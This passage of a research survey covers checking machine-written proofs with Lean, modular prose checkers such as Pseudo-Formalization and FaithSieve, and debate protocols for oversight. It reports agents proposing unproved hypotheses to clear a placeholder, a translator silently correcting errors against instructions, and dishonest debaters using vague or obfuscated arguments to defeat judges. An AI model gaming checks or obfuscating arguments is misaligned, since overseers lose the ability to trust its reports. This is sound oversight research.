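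A check for `sorry` placeholders would miss both incomplete formal statements and unproved hypotheses added to a theorem. On 29 April, only one `sorry` remained, but 114 of the 283 formal statements in the blueprint were still incomplete. A week and a half later, the team rejected a change that would have removed the last `sorry` by adding two unproved hypotheses to the main theorem. Instead, the agents restored the paper's statements, and the number of placeholders rose to ten before the last one was filled in on 23 May.

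### The 25 gap notes

Each note recorded the paper's claim, the obstacle, a proposed correction and its effect on later results. All 25 notes were closed by 23 June.

| What the team did | Notes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Found no discrepancy | 9 | A ten-step chain of approximations does add up to the printed total. |
| Repaired the formalization | 13 | A printed inequality fails in one case, and the formal proof uses a sharper one. |
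| Corrected a formal theorem statement | 3 | The main theorem needs a larger value of k than the paper requires. |

The inequality in the second row comes from a step that extends the result from m variables to m + 1. The printed proof needs

(1 + 1/(100m)) × (m² + 3) ≤ (m + 1)²

for every m from 1 upwards. At m = 1, the left side is 1.01 × 4 = 4.04 and the right side is 4. The inequality holds for every larger m, so a reader who tried 2 or 10 would see nothing wrong.

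Two of the corrections concern a parameter k. The printed theorem requires k to be at least md, where d is the degree of the polynomial, but a later step in the proof needs k to be at least 400md. The printed condition also allows k to be zero when d is zero. The theorem's error bound is a multiple of k², so it would then imply perfect agreement even from provers who sometimes fail the test. The formal theorem therefore also requires k to be greater than zero. The third correction rewords an intermediate theorem that is impossible as printed.

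The labels in the table describe what the team changed, not where the fault lay. At least five of the thirteen notes in the second row come from errors in the printed proof, including the failed inequality. In others, an agent had formalized the paper incorrectly. None of the faults changed the main conclusion. The printed error bound still holds under the corrected conditions, and the team later proved a stronger one.

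The 25 notes do not give a miss rate for the printed proof. The formal version cannot contain a bad inference, but if the agents worked around a faulty printed step without noticing the fault, nobody would have filed a note. People also have to judge whether the formal theorems match the printed ones. The team traced the definitions down to Lean's basic concepts, and one of the people who wrote the original paper checked the main statements. He knows better than anyone what the theorem should say, but a second expert would have been more likely to notice an assumption that he takes for granted.

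### Faults in other published proofs

In *ProofLoom*, Wang, Li and Yuan (2026) later ran a similar audit on a larger set of sources. They built a system that formalizes algorithms for optimization under uncertainty, along with the proofs that they converge. Of the 33 formalizations it completed, 22 exposed a total of 28 problems in the published sources, including wrong formulas, gaps in proofs and a textbook corollary refuted by a counterexample.

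Many gaps are in steps that look too obvious to explain. In one textbook proof, an algorithm moves from point to point using noisy measurements. The proof assumes that the noise averages out to zero at any fixed point, but applies this assumption at the algorithm's current position, which depends on earlier noise. The step is sound if the noise in each new measurement is independent of the earlier noise, and the formal version has to state this condition and prove that the step follows from it.

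When a proof gets stuck at such a step, the system may revise its formal description of the algorithm. The easiest revision is to assume the missing fact, which changes the claim. Wang and colleagues therefore require each revision to list the facts that the source derives rather than assumes. Each listed fact must already be proved or remain recorded as still to be proved, and none may become a new assumption. A separate judge model enforces this rule by comparing the revision with the source. In a test on 43 obstacles, removing the judge raised the number of incorrect repairs from one to six.

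### From years to weeks

Before language models could write Lean code, large formalizations took teams of specialists years. The best known include those of the odd order theorem, which is about finite groups, and the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack balls.

| Formalization | Lines of code | Time to write |
|---|---|---|
| Odd order theorem | over 150,000 | years |
| Kepler conjecture | over 500,000 | years |
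| Mathlib | 2.3 million | nine years |
| Polynomial test behind MIP* = RE, 2026 | 126,367 | 63 days |
| Second part of MIP* = RE, 2026 | 118,732 | 298.5 hours |
| Answer to a question of Erdős, 2026 | 1.2 million | three weeks |
| Answer to a question of Grothendieck, 2026 | 1,076 | four hours |

Lines of code are a rough measure of effort, because machine-written code is often longer than it needs to be. Even so, Lu and colleagues produced nearly as much code in nine weeks as the entire formal proof of the odd order theorem required.

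Their agents used 30.1 billion tokens, about 238,000 for each line of the finished library. Nearly all of these were input tokens, because an agent rereads its files and the error messages at every turn. The metered cost was $10,182, which excludes at least 9.4 billion tokens sent through services that recorded no price. If those tokens cost the same on average, the total would be about $15,000, or $150 per page of the original proof. With newer models, the second part took 13.7 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per line.

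Human time is harder to estimate. If all four researchers had worked full time for the 63 days, the total would be about 250 person-days. The actual total for that period is probably lower, because the agents wrote all the code and one of the four mainly provided computing support. But tidying the library and aligning its statements with the paper took another month.

Learning to check a formalization takes much less time. Taylor, who describes himself as probably the worst student in his Lean course, found about ten hours of classes enough to confirm that models had formalized his own papers correctly. However, he already knew the intended statements of the theorems, unlike an overseer reading a stranger's proof.

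### Arguments that Lean cannot yet check

The main obstacle within mathematics is missing definitions. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. A model can write those lines, but until an expert reads them, nobody knows whether a proof that uses them would prove the actual Hodge conjecture.

Other arguments can be formalized, but doing so takes a lot of work. The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the original. It was about 30 for the polynomial test, assuming 40 lines to a printed page. The blog Computational Complexity suggests that the factor is very large for the theory of computation, and a commenter there reports a factor of around 1,000 for three formalizations involving Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of a computer. Much of the extra length comes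 from tracking what the machine writes on each tape, which a textbook leaves to the reader.

Vague wording also makes translation harder, because the translator has to choose one meaning. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is even harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program halts. Their theorem is about all possible texts, so it does not rule out a faithful translation of any particular one.

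Outside mathematics, Lean cannot check most of what could be wrong with an argument. Sienicki and Sienicki note that formal deduction usually cannot settle whether a scientific claim is valid. An argument in physics depends on whether its approximations apply, and one in biology depends even more on observation. In the simpler case of the report on the county's bridges, Lean could confirm from the traffic figures that Ferry Bridge is overloaded, and that the county should replace it if it should replace every overloaded bridge. But the formal version would treat the traffic figures and the rule about replacing overloaded bridges as hypotheses, and Lean would accept the argument even if both were false.

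## Rewriting an argument into small modules and checking each one

A Lean proof is easy to check partly because every lemma lists its assumptions and a reader can check each lemma without rereading the rest of the proof. Ordinary prose can have these properties if a model rewrites it into small, self-contained parts. Two systems from 2026 do this. Pseudo-Formalization keeps everything in prose and has a model check each part, while FaithSieve translates selected parts into Lean.

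### What a module contains

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* defines a module as three pieces of text, (P, c, π), where P is a set of premises, c is a conclusion and π is a proof of c. The dependency graph here links whole modules instead of single steps. A second structure records scope. If a section begins "let S be a vector space", every module inside it inherits that premise without repeating it. Each module inherits from at most one parent, because two parents might give conflicting premises. The proof in a module may therefore use:

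its own premises P, plus the premises of every module that encloses it

The earlier proof about primes might become three modules.

| Module | Own premises | Conclusion | Proof | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | p is a prime greater than 3 | p² − 1 is a multiple of 24 | Steps 2, 7 and 8 | A and B |
| A, inside the theorem | none | (p − 1)(p + 1) is a multiple of 8 | Steps 1, 3, 4 and 5 | none |
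| B, inside the theorem | none | (p − 1)(p + 1) is a multiple of 3 | Step 6 | none |

When checking the theorem, the model assumes the conclusions of A and B and checks only whether the theorem follows from them, which it does. The model can detect the reversed condition in Step 5 only when it checks A, and flagging the error there does not invalidate B.

Models tend to do worse as their input gets longer, so short checks should be more reliable. Suppose that no module's premises, conclusion or proof is longer than L characters, and that modules are nested at most D levels deep. The paper proves that the text needed for one check is then at most a constant times L(L + D + 1). This bound does not depend on the number of modules, which only affects how many checks are needed. The theorem does not guarantee that the checker judges the text correctly.

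### From prose to a verdict

The procedure has four stages:

1. A model rewrites the argument as modules, under instructions not to repair or strengthen anything. A separate check compares the modules with the original, and the rewriter gets up to three attempts on competition proofs. If discrepancies remain after that, the system carries on with the last version.
2. The model checks each module separately. It classes any fault as a gap that needs a substantial new argument, a routine detail left out, or a wrong justification that is easy to repair.
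3. A last call, the calibrator, compares the reported faults with the original text. It discards those that the rewriting introduced and applies whatever level of strictness the overseer has chosen.
4. The system repeats all this k times and keeps every fault that any run reports, so one flag is enough to reject.

Step 5 belongs in the third class of fault because the product is a multiple of 8, but not for the reason given. The calibrator's instructions determine whether that counts as an error.

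Checking modules separately caught an error in a solution to a 2024 olympiad problem. An early lemma proves that a set S cannot contain both d and −d, but a later proof uses it as if it proved that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The two passages are some distance apart in the original solution. The rewritten version gave the checker the lemma's exact statement alongside the proof that misuses it, and the checker flagged the proof.

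Rejecting an argument on one flag is much stricter than the eight-of-twelve voting rule described earlier. More runs can only add flags, so the miss rate falls and false alarms rise. An overseer can choose k according to whether misses or false alarms matter more.

### Competition proofs, papers and refereed solutions

The researchers compared Pseudo-Formalization with a direct judge, the same model reading the whole argument at once, and gave both the same number of runs. On the 200 olympiad-level solutions in *Hard2Verify*, with GPT-5.4 mini, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but Pseudo-Formalization flagged 28% fewer sound steps per solution.

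Errors in research papers were much harder to find. The researchers collected 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors, each in a named lemma, theorem or proposition that the papers' authors had later corrected. In one paper, the author had overlooked one of the two equations that define a set, and no longer knew whether the main result was true. After eight runs, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the errors, though Pseudo-Formalization missed fewer and raised fewer flags that matched none of the known errors. If each run had found 30% of the errors independently, eight runs would have found 94%, so either single runs found far less than 30% or they repeatedly missed the same errors.

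The true miss rate may be higher than reported, because a flag counted as a hit if it pointed anywhere inside the corrected result, even for the wrong reason. The true false-alarm rate may be lower, because some unmatched flags may be real errors that the authors never disclosed. The size of the test set is also uncertain. An appendix lists 35 papers after a final screening, but the main text and the cost figures refer to 100.

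The third test used the 16 proofs from First Proof on which referees had agreed. These proofs contain 24 errors, and a flag counted only if it correctly described both the fault and its location. In both methods, GPT-5.5 had web search and instructions to find the exact wording of every theorem the proof cites, check the theorem's conditions one by one, and look for counterexamples. These checks suit machine-written proofs, which sometimes cite theorems that do not exist.

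| Single run on 16 refereed proofs | Direct judge | Pseudo-Formalization |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Miss rate | 46% | 34% |
| Precision | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The difference in recall is about three errors out of 24. With more runs, Pseudo-Formalization's recall rose to 0.71, while the direct judge's barely changed. A language model decided whether each flag matched a referee's objection. The researchers checked eight of the matches the model had credited to Pseudo-Formalization and agreed with six. If a quarter of all Pseudo-Formalization's matches were wrong, its recall would be nearer 0.5, and the direct judge's recall might fall too.

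The prompts may also have helped both methods find one error. Their example of a well-described fault is a proof that applies a theorem to every point when the theorem holds only for almost every point. First Proof's referees had found the same fault in one of the solutions.

### Where the gain comes from, and its price

The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time and reran it on *Hard2Verify*.

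| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No comparison of the modules with the original | Slightly worse, and about a quarter cheaper |
| One call reads all the modules together | Worse, but still better than the direct judge |
| One call for each original step, with the whole solution in view | Fewer false flags, but many more misses |
| One call for each original step, seen alone | Worse still on both counts |
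| No calibrator to reject false flags | Worse than the direct judge |

The rewriting itself helps, perhaps because it states premises that the original leaves implicit. Splitting the work into many calls does not explain the improvement, since with one call per original step, the system needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many errors as the direct judge found in one call.

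The calibrator matters just as much, and it doesn't work on separate modules. In the *Hard2Verify* version, it reads the whole solution, regrades every step and can add errors that the module checks missed, so the final verdict still depends partly on a model that reads everything at once. The calibrator is more limited in the version for refereed proofs, where it can dismiss a flag only by quoting the passage of the original that supplies the missing reasoning.

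Eight runs cost $264 on the 200 competition solutions, compared with $30 for the direct judge. On the papers, they cost $772, or nearly $8 per paper, compared with $76 for the direct judge. Rewriting the competition solutions and comparing the rewrites with the originals made up about half of the cost on that set. For the refereed proofs, the researchers saved money by rewriting each proof once and using that version in every run. If the rewrite leaves out an error from the original proof, every run will miss it.

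### Choosing which steps to check in Lean

In *FaithSieve*, Wang and colleagues seek firmer evidence than a model's opinion. A model first splits each numbered step into substeps with one inference each, again without correcting anything. It then writes a tree of proof states. A state is a pair (Γ, G), where Γ lists the facts and assumptions available at that point and G is the goal still to prove. Each substep adds a fact to Γ, changes G, or splits the state into cases, producing one or more new states. For instance, if a proof considers odd and even m separately, one new state has "m is odd" in Γ and the other has "m is even".

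Checking every move in Lean would be too slow, so a model rates how suspicious each one looks, from 0 to 1. The system selects the earliest move rated above 0.6, along with up to six moves before it, since an error may become noticeable only some steps later. On the olympiad-style proofs, it selected 1,720 of 5,458 moves (just under a third) as candidates for closer checking.

Each selected move becomes one or more obligations, which are statements that must be true for the move to be sound. The form of each obligation depends on what the move does.

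| Move | Obligation |
|---|---|
| Adds a fact | The fact follows from what is already available. |
| Rewrites an expression | The new expression equals the old one. |
| Replaces the goal | Proving the new goal is enough to prove the old one. |
| Splits into cases | The cases cover every possibility. |
| Chooses an example | The example has the required property. |

A move that adds a fact and replaces the goal produces two obligations, one for the fact and one for the new goal, so that the check of the new goal can't rely on an unchecked fact.

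The system checks plain arithmetic with SymPy, a symbolic mathematics program. For other obligations, a model writes a Lean statement and has ten minutes to prove it or, if the step looked suspicious, to prove its negation or find a counterexample. If these attempts fail, the result is "inconclusive" and does not count against the step. The system then maps the results back to the original numbered steps and reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If no step has such evidence, a model weighs the remaining evidence.

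One proof included the equation X² + 7 = (X² + 2)² + 1 + 1 + 1. At X = 1 the left side is 8 and the right side is 12, and Lean confirmed that the two expressions differ. Another proof derived 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14, then gave a = 4/3. Lean proved that a is not 4/3, but it did not check Wang and colleagues' explanation of the example, which wrongly gives the correct value as 4/5. Adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5.

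### Scoring the translation

Before any proof attempt, a model acts as a gate and scores how faithful the Lean statement is to the obligation:

faithfulness = √(S_prem × S_conc) × S_hol

S_prem averages the scores for how well the statement preserves each premise, and S_conc does the same for each part of the conclusion. Each score is between 0 (missing or contradicted) and 1 (fully preserved). S_hol averages five marks for whether the statement concerns the right inference, keeps the same objects, runs in the right direction, keeps premises and conclusions in their roles, and is not trivial.

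Suppose an obligation has two premises and the Lean statement drops one. If the conclusion is intact and S_hol is 0.9, the score is √(0.5 × 1) × 0.9, or about 0.64. Because S_hol is an average, it can be high even when a statement has a fatal fault. A statement with a reversed implication might get 0 for direction and 1 for the other four marks, which gives S_hol = 0.8. The gate therefore also requires the conclusion, the direction and the roles to pass individually. When a statement fails, the model revises it using a report of what changed.

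### Fewer false alarms, about as many misses

The table compares FaithSieve with a direct judge on the two sets of proofs introduced earlier. Both use GPT-5.4.

| | Olympiad-style, direct | Olympiad-style, FaithSieve | University, direct | University, FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 72.3% | 81.4% | 75.0% | 84.5% |
| Flawed proofs accepted | 8 of 197 (4%) | 8 of 197 (4%) | 4 of 70 (6%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |
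| Sound proofs rejected | 33 of 153 (22%) | 14 of 153 (9%) | 22 of 130 (17%) | 9 of 130 (7%) |
| Flawed proofs with the right step named | 133 of 197 (68%) | 146 of 197 (74%) | 42 of 70 (60%) | 48 of 70 (69%) |

Across both sets, FaithSieve gave exactly the right answer on 51 more proofs than the direct judge. Of that gain, 32 came from rejecting fewer sound proofs and 19 from naming the right step more often. FaithSieve did not detect more flawed proofs, but there was little room for improvement because the direct judge had accepted only 12 of the 267 flawed proofs, all written by the older GPT-4o. It is unknown how many subtler errors from a current model FaithSieve would miss.

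FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens per problem, 137 times as many as the direct judge. With the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, it reached 74.0% exact accuracy on the olympiad-style proofs, slightly above GPT-5.4 reading them directly. Qwen3.5-9B alone scored 53.7%.

Removing parts of the system shows how much each contributed on these proofs.

| Version | GPT-5.4, exact | Qwen3.5-9B, exact |
|---|---|---|
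| Full system | 81.4% | 74.0% |
| Tree of proof states, without closer checks | 75.7% | 65.7% |
| Small moves checked in prose only | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| Direct judge | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| Faithfulness gate switched off or loosened | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| Original steps not split into small moves | 60.9% | 62.3% |

The smaller model gained mostly from the splitting, and formal evidence added only 3 points. For GPT-5.4, formal evidence added 8 points over checking small moves in prose. But when unfaithful translations could be accepted more easily, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than with no structure.

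Wang and colleagues also tested whether a system working entirely in prose would do as well with a similar number of tokens. On the 200 simpler tasks used for the 241-vote experiment, a Qwen3.5-9B system split up each argument and had challengers and defenders dispute the doubtful steps. It used 83% as many tokens as FaithSieve and reached an exact accuracy of 55.5%, compared with FaithSieve's 61.0%, a difference of 11 tasks.

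### Where the original error can disappear

Each time a model rewrites an argument, it may accidentally correct an error. Two experts compared 50 proofs with FaithSieve's split versions and found that 43 still had the original first error. In a separate audit, the search for suspicious moves covered the first error in 23 of 25 flawed proofs. Both audits were small, but if their rates hold generally, about 79% of first errors reach the closer checks intact (0.86 × 0.92). FaithSieve named the right step in a similar share of flawed olympiad-style proofs, 74%, so many of its mistakes may come from these early stages.

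The faithfulness gate also accepts many unfaithful statements. Experts judged 20 of 135 Lean statements unfaithful, and the gate had accepted 13 of those 20. Some of the 13 were trivially true, some had extra assumptions, and some made a weaker claim than the original. The gate also rejected 10 of the 115 faithful statements. Of the statements it accepted, 11% were unfaithful.

Wrong steps are especially likely to be translated unfaithfully, which can hide their errors from the checker. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that translates undergraduates' linear algebra proofs into Lean and checks them one step at a time. Experts found that it had translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully (2%), but 22 of 117 wrong ones (19%). The most common cause was a small slip by the student, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, that left an expression Lean could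 not read as a statement. The translating model kept editing until Lean accepted the statement, and so corrected the student's mistake despite instructions not to.

Guo and colleagues report that, when the translation was faithful, the tool wrongly flagged 40 of 1,020 correct steps and passed only one of 95 wrong steps. It had misclassified that step as a restatement of a known fact, which it does not check. The messages that came with its flags were less reliable, and only 61 of 97 correctly described what was wrong.

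LeanSide guards against silent correction by translating each Lean statement back into ordinary language and showing it to the student, who can say whether it matches what they meant. The model that translates back never sees the student's text, so it can't copy it. *HERMES* (2025) automates the comparison by having a language model decide whether the original step and the back-translated one are equivalent. An overseer who can't ask the writer could use this automated comparison, although it again depends on a model's judgment.

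A faithful statement can still test the wrong thing when a bad step has a true conclusion. FaithSieve carries every earlier fact forward, so a check of Step 5 in the proof about primes might take either of these forms:

- With all the earlier facts: if p is odd and (p − 1)(p + 1) is a multiple of 4, then (p − 1)(p + 1) is a multiple of 8.
- With only the premise that the step uses: if a number is a multiple of 4, then it is a multiple of 8.

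The first statement is true, and Lean could prove it from the fact that p is odd, without using the reversed condition. The second is false, and 12 is a counterexample. The formal statement should include only the premises that the written step relies on, so that the check tests the inference rather than the conclusion. PARC restricts the premises in the same way when it checks steps in prose.

### When Lean cannot prove a sound step

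*ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) turned textbook solutions to 3,015 calculus and analysis exercises into 26,116 single-step statements, each with a known Lean proof. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each proved 87.9% of a sample of 280 steps, with eight attempts per step. They proved only 21.4% and 13.9%, respectively, of the complete exercises those steps came from. Single steps are much easier partly because the earlier results are given as premises.

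Even so, a checker that treated every failed proof as an error would wrongly flag about 12% of these steps, or 24 in an argument of 200 sound steps. With one attempt per step, GPT-5.6 Sol would wrongly flag about 21%. This is a good reason to keep "refuted" separate from "inconclusive", as FaithSieve does. Xie and colleagues did not test whether models could detect unsound steps.

A successful proof can also be uninformative. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) tried having a model write a complete Lean proof after each piece of reasoning to provide training rewards. This gave a usable signal in only 13.8% of cases on one set of logic problems and 4.4% on a harder one. The few proofs that Lean accepted usually consisted of a single automatic command, which showed nothing about the steps in the prose. The paper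 instead has the model write its steps in a simpler structured format. *LeanPRM* (2026), which produces training data for checkers of prose proofs, still uses Lean but requires a one-sentence explanation of each small Lean step. If Lean rejects a step because the reasoning is faulty, *LeanPRM* labels the matching sentence as the error.

### Checking steps outside mathematics

Formal checks of single steps also work on puzzles with exact rules, but the puzzle and the checker may define "false" differently. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) used Lean to check answers to logic questions based on lists of facts and rules. Lean's results matched 99.0% of the answers labelled true but only 36.6% of those labelled false. The puzzles count a statement as false if it does not follow from the facts and rules, whereas Lean needs a proof that it is false. A report makes the same assumption when it infers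 from a missing record that an event never happened, and a formal translation would have to state that assumption as a premise.

*VeriCoT* (2025) checks a model's reasoning for logical consistency in less tidy fields. The table shows how often the reasoning passed, and whether answers were more likely to be right when it did.

| Questions | Reasoning that passed | Right answers overall | Right answers among those that passed |
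|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% |
| Biomedicine | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% |
| Law | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% |

A pass is strong evidence that an answer is right in the logic puzzles but adds very little in biomedicine, where 84.3% of the answers that passed were right, compared with 81.4% of all answers. These figures come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and a newer one might translate more of the reasoning successfully. Most of the legal and biomedical answers did not pass, but four in five of those were right, so a failure is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. The passes also depend on premises that VeriCoT generates itself. Without them, it passed only 0.6% of the legal answers, so an overseer would need to read the added premises before relying on a pass.

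## Having two models contest the argument

Checking every step or module separately takes more work as an argument grows. An overseer could instead have a second model dispute the argument, then check only the point where the two models disagree. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this arrangement, called debate, in 2018. Each model tries to convince a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and risks having its opponent expose any false claim it makes.

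### Finding the disputed step by halving

Suppose two models add up the same 1,024 invoices in the same order and reach different totals. Both started from zero, so at some invoice they went from agreeing on the running total to disagreeing. The overseer can find such an invoice by bisection:

1. Both models state their total after invoice 512, and neither may change it later.
2. If the totals differ, the overseer looks in the first half. If they match, the overseer looks in the second.
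3. The models then state their totals at the middle of that half, and so on.

Each round halves the number of invoices in dispute, so after ten rounds only one is left (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The models agree on the total before this invoice and disagree on the total after it, so the overseer can settle the dispute with one addition. A million invoices would take 20 rounds. The first error may be at an earlier invoice, because two mistakes can cancel out and make the totals agree again for a while. If both models misread an invoice in the same way, bisection will not find the error.

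An opponent who already knows where the error is can skip the rounds. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse a debate in which one side writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a single bad one. If the computation consists of s simple logic gates, the judge has to read at most

log₂(s) + 3 bits

The judge reads the gate's address, whose length in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of gates, plus three bits for the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. That makes 13 bits for 1,024 gates and about 23 for a million. But the proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent always finds the error. The bit count also measures only how much the judge reads, and a step in a real argument takes longer to understand than a logic gate.

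Bisection needs a definite state after each step that both models describe the same way and that contains everything later steps use. A running total is such a state, but prose rarely has one. Halfway through a proof, the state is everything established so far, plus every definition and assumption in force. Two solutions to the same problem may also take different routes and share no midpoint.

The opponent also has to identify which half contains the error. With the invoices, it does this by doing the sum itself. In the eight-step proof about primes, an opponent that has identified Step 5 as bad can narrow the dispute to Steps 5 to 8, then Steps 5 and 6, then Step 5. If it has established only that the proof is flawed, it can't tell whether to dispute Steps 1 to 4 or Steps 5 to 8.

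### Recursive debate and obfuscated arguments

Recursive debate extends the method to arguments without running totals. One debater splits its claim into subclaims, the opponent chooses one to dispute, and they repeat this until the judge can decide the disputed subclaim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model submits a large change to a program. Its opponent says that one function returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function line by line, and the opponent disputes a line that calls a library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is in use, which the judge can look up without understanding the program.

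*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported tests of such debates with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters would say something vague early on and later choose whichever meaning suited them. For debates between models, Barnes and Christiano proposed saving a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. Because the copy has not seen the rest of the debate, it has to commit to one meaning or risk contradicting the original.

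They found no remedy for another tactic, the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into subclaims whose flaw nobody can find. Take the question of whether 8,633 is prime. It is not, since 89 × 97 = 8,633. Any number that is not prime has a factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 93, so a debater who wants to show that 8,633 is prime can offer three subclaims:

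- No number from 2 to 30 divides it.
- No number from 31 to 60 divides it.
- No number from 61 to 92 divides it.

The last is false, as a few dozen divisions will show. The same debate could be held with 8,633 replaced by RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose factors nobody has announced. A quick test proves that RSA-2048 is not prime, so both debaters know that one of the subclaims must be false, but neither can say which. If the honest debater has to guess which half to dispute in each of ten rounds, it will be right every time in only one debate out of 1,024.

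Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest side could explain that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves nothing. They were more worried about ordinary physics questions, such as those about an iceberg and a ball on a string. In these debates, the dishonest debater repeatedly picks a relevant subclaim that has about an even chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong, and argues that it supports the answer. With ten independent subclaims of this kind, the chance that all are true is about one in 1,000, but even the dishonest debater does not know which are false.

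As far as the researchers could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied. They do not report how often judges accepted one. Honest arguments were hard to tell apart from these because they were also long and failed if any of many statements was wrong. Two honest arguments had about 30 statements each with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a final statement to side with the honest debater on it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer may be able to trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw if it were wrong, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it.

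If the first debater had to write out the whole argument in a form people can check, no one would need to choose which parts to examine. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this version can be far too long for a model to produce, even when a version another model could check is short.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the opponent's task so that it no longer has to find the flaw. Their opponent, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

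1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover gets a small starting payment if a random draw with that probability matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, about right or too high, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
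4. A random draw from these probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and an agreed rule combines them into a result for the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
5. The prover receives a payoff, and the estimator loses the same amount.
6. The prover picks the subclaim whose probability it thinks is furthest off, and the debaters repeat Steps 2 to 5 for that subclaim. In the last round, a person judges the subclaim, and the verdict replaces the random result.

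The payoff in each round is:

payoff = weight × direction × (result − the estimator's earlier probability)

The direction is 1 if the prover's answer was "too low", −1 if it was "too high" and 0 if it was "about right". The weight increases each round and reaches 1 in the last.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that a huge number is prime and splits the possible factors into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. The estimator has run the quick test, so it gives "prime" a probability of 0. It gives each subclaim "no factor in this range" a probability of 90%, with exactly one of the ten false. Every random draw then makes the number not prime, which matches the estimator's probability of 0, so the prover gains nothing. Next, the prover picks a range and claims that 90% is too low. If a person could judge that range, the prover would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9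 the other time, which averages out to zero even though the estimator doesn't know where the factor is.

A dishonest estimator could use the same trick against a sound proof of 100 steps. It would estimate a 99% chance that each step is correct, a 100% chance that exactly one is false, and a 0% chance that the conclusion holds. The honest prover rates every step as correct, but it can challenge only one step, where the estimate is off by one percentage point.

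To rule this out, the theorem assumes stability, which means that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion can be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number. For the 100-step proof, ρ is 100. If the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is only 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to turn out not to support the drug before the majority was lost.

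The theorem has two parts, in which d is the number of times the prover can split a claim:

- An honest prover that has a stable split and can answer every subclaim earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does.
- Against any prover, some estimator with moderately more computing power can hold the average payoff to (the share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small margin.

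A prover therefore receives less reward the more often it answers wrongly, and training that reaches the game's equilibrium should produce a prover that answers nearly all questions correctly. An honest prover may lose if the only available splits are unstable, but a dishonest prover gains nothing in that case.

The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong on any one of them. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of subclaims in a split. For ten subclaims this is about a billion, so splits have to be small. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the right answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. The first version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in the main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three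 researchers, now co-authors, found and fixed the error.

Another drawback for an auditor is that the method may not identify the bad step. If neither side can find the flaw, the prover loses, and the overseer learns only not to rely on the argument. Mathematical proofs are also the method's worst case, because every step has to hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might one day prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and keep this kind of debate for less exact evidence.

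### The October 2026 protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), co-written by two of the researchers who corrected the theorem, replaces the probabilities with a simpler test. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent then calculates how sensitive the claim is to errors in those answers, on a scale equivalent to ρ. If the result is above an agreed limit, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues on it. After d rounds, a person judges the remaining subclaim.

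Suppose a claim holds if a majority of the papers in a field support it, and the prover lists two-thirds of them as supporting. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the listed papers do not support it, so checking one at random finds a mistake at least 25% of the time. But if the prover lists only 50 papers out of 99, a single mistake removes the majority. The sensitivity is then 50, and the prover loses under a limit of 4.

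When the prover's answer is false, one debate catches it with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, where ρ is the limit and d is the number of rounds. With 99 subclaims in each split, three rounds and a limit of 4, a person might have to judge any one of about 970,000 final subclaims. Each debate ends with one human judgment and catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/64, so about 190 debates would catch it with 95% probability.

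The saving disappears for a proof. If the prover halves 1,024 steps ten times and both halves must be sound each time, ρ is 2 and a debate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding a single bad step. A 95% chance of finding it would take about 3,070 debates, which is three times as many judgments as reading every step once. Bisection needs only ten rounds for the same proof, but the opponent has to know where the error is.

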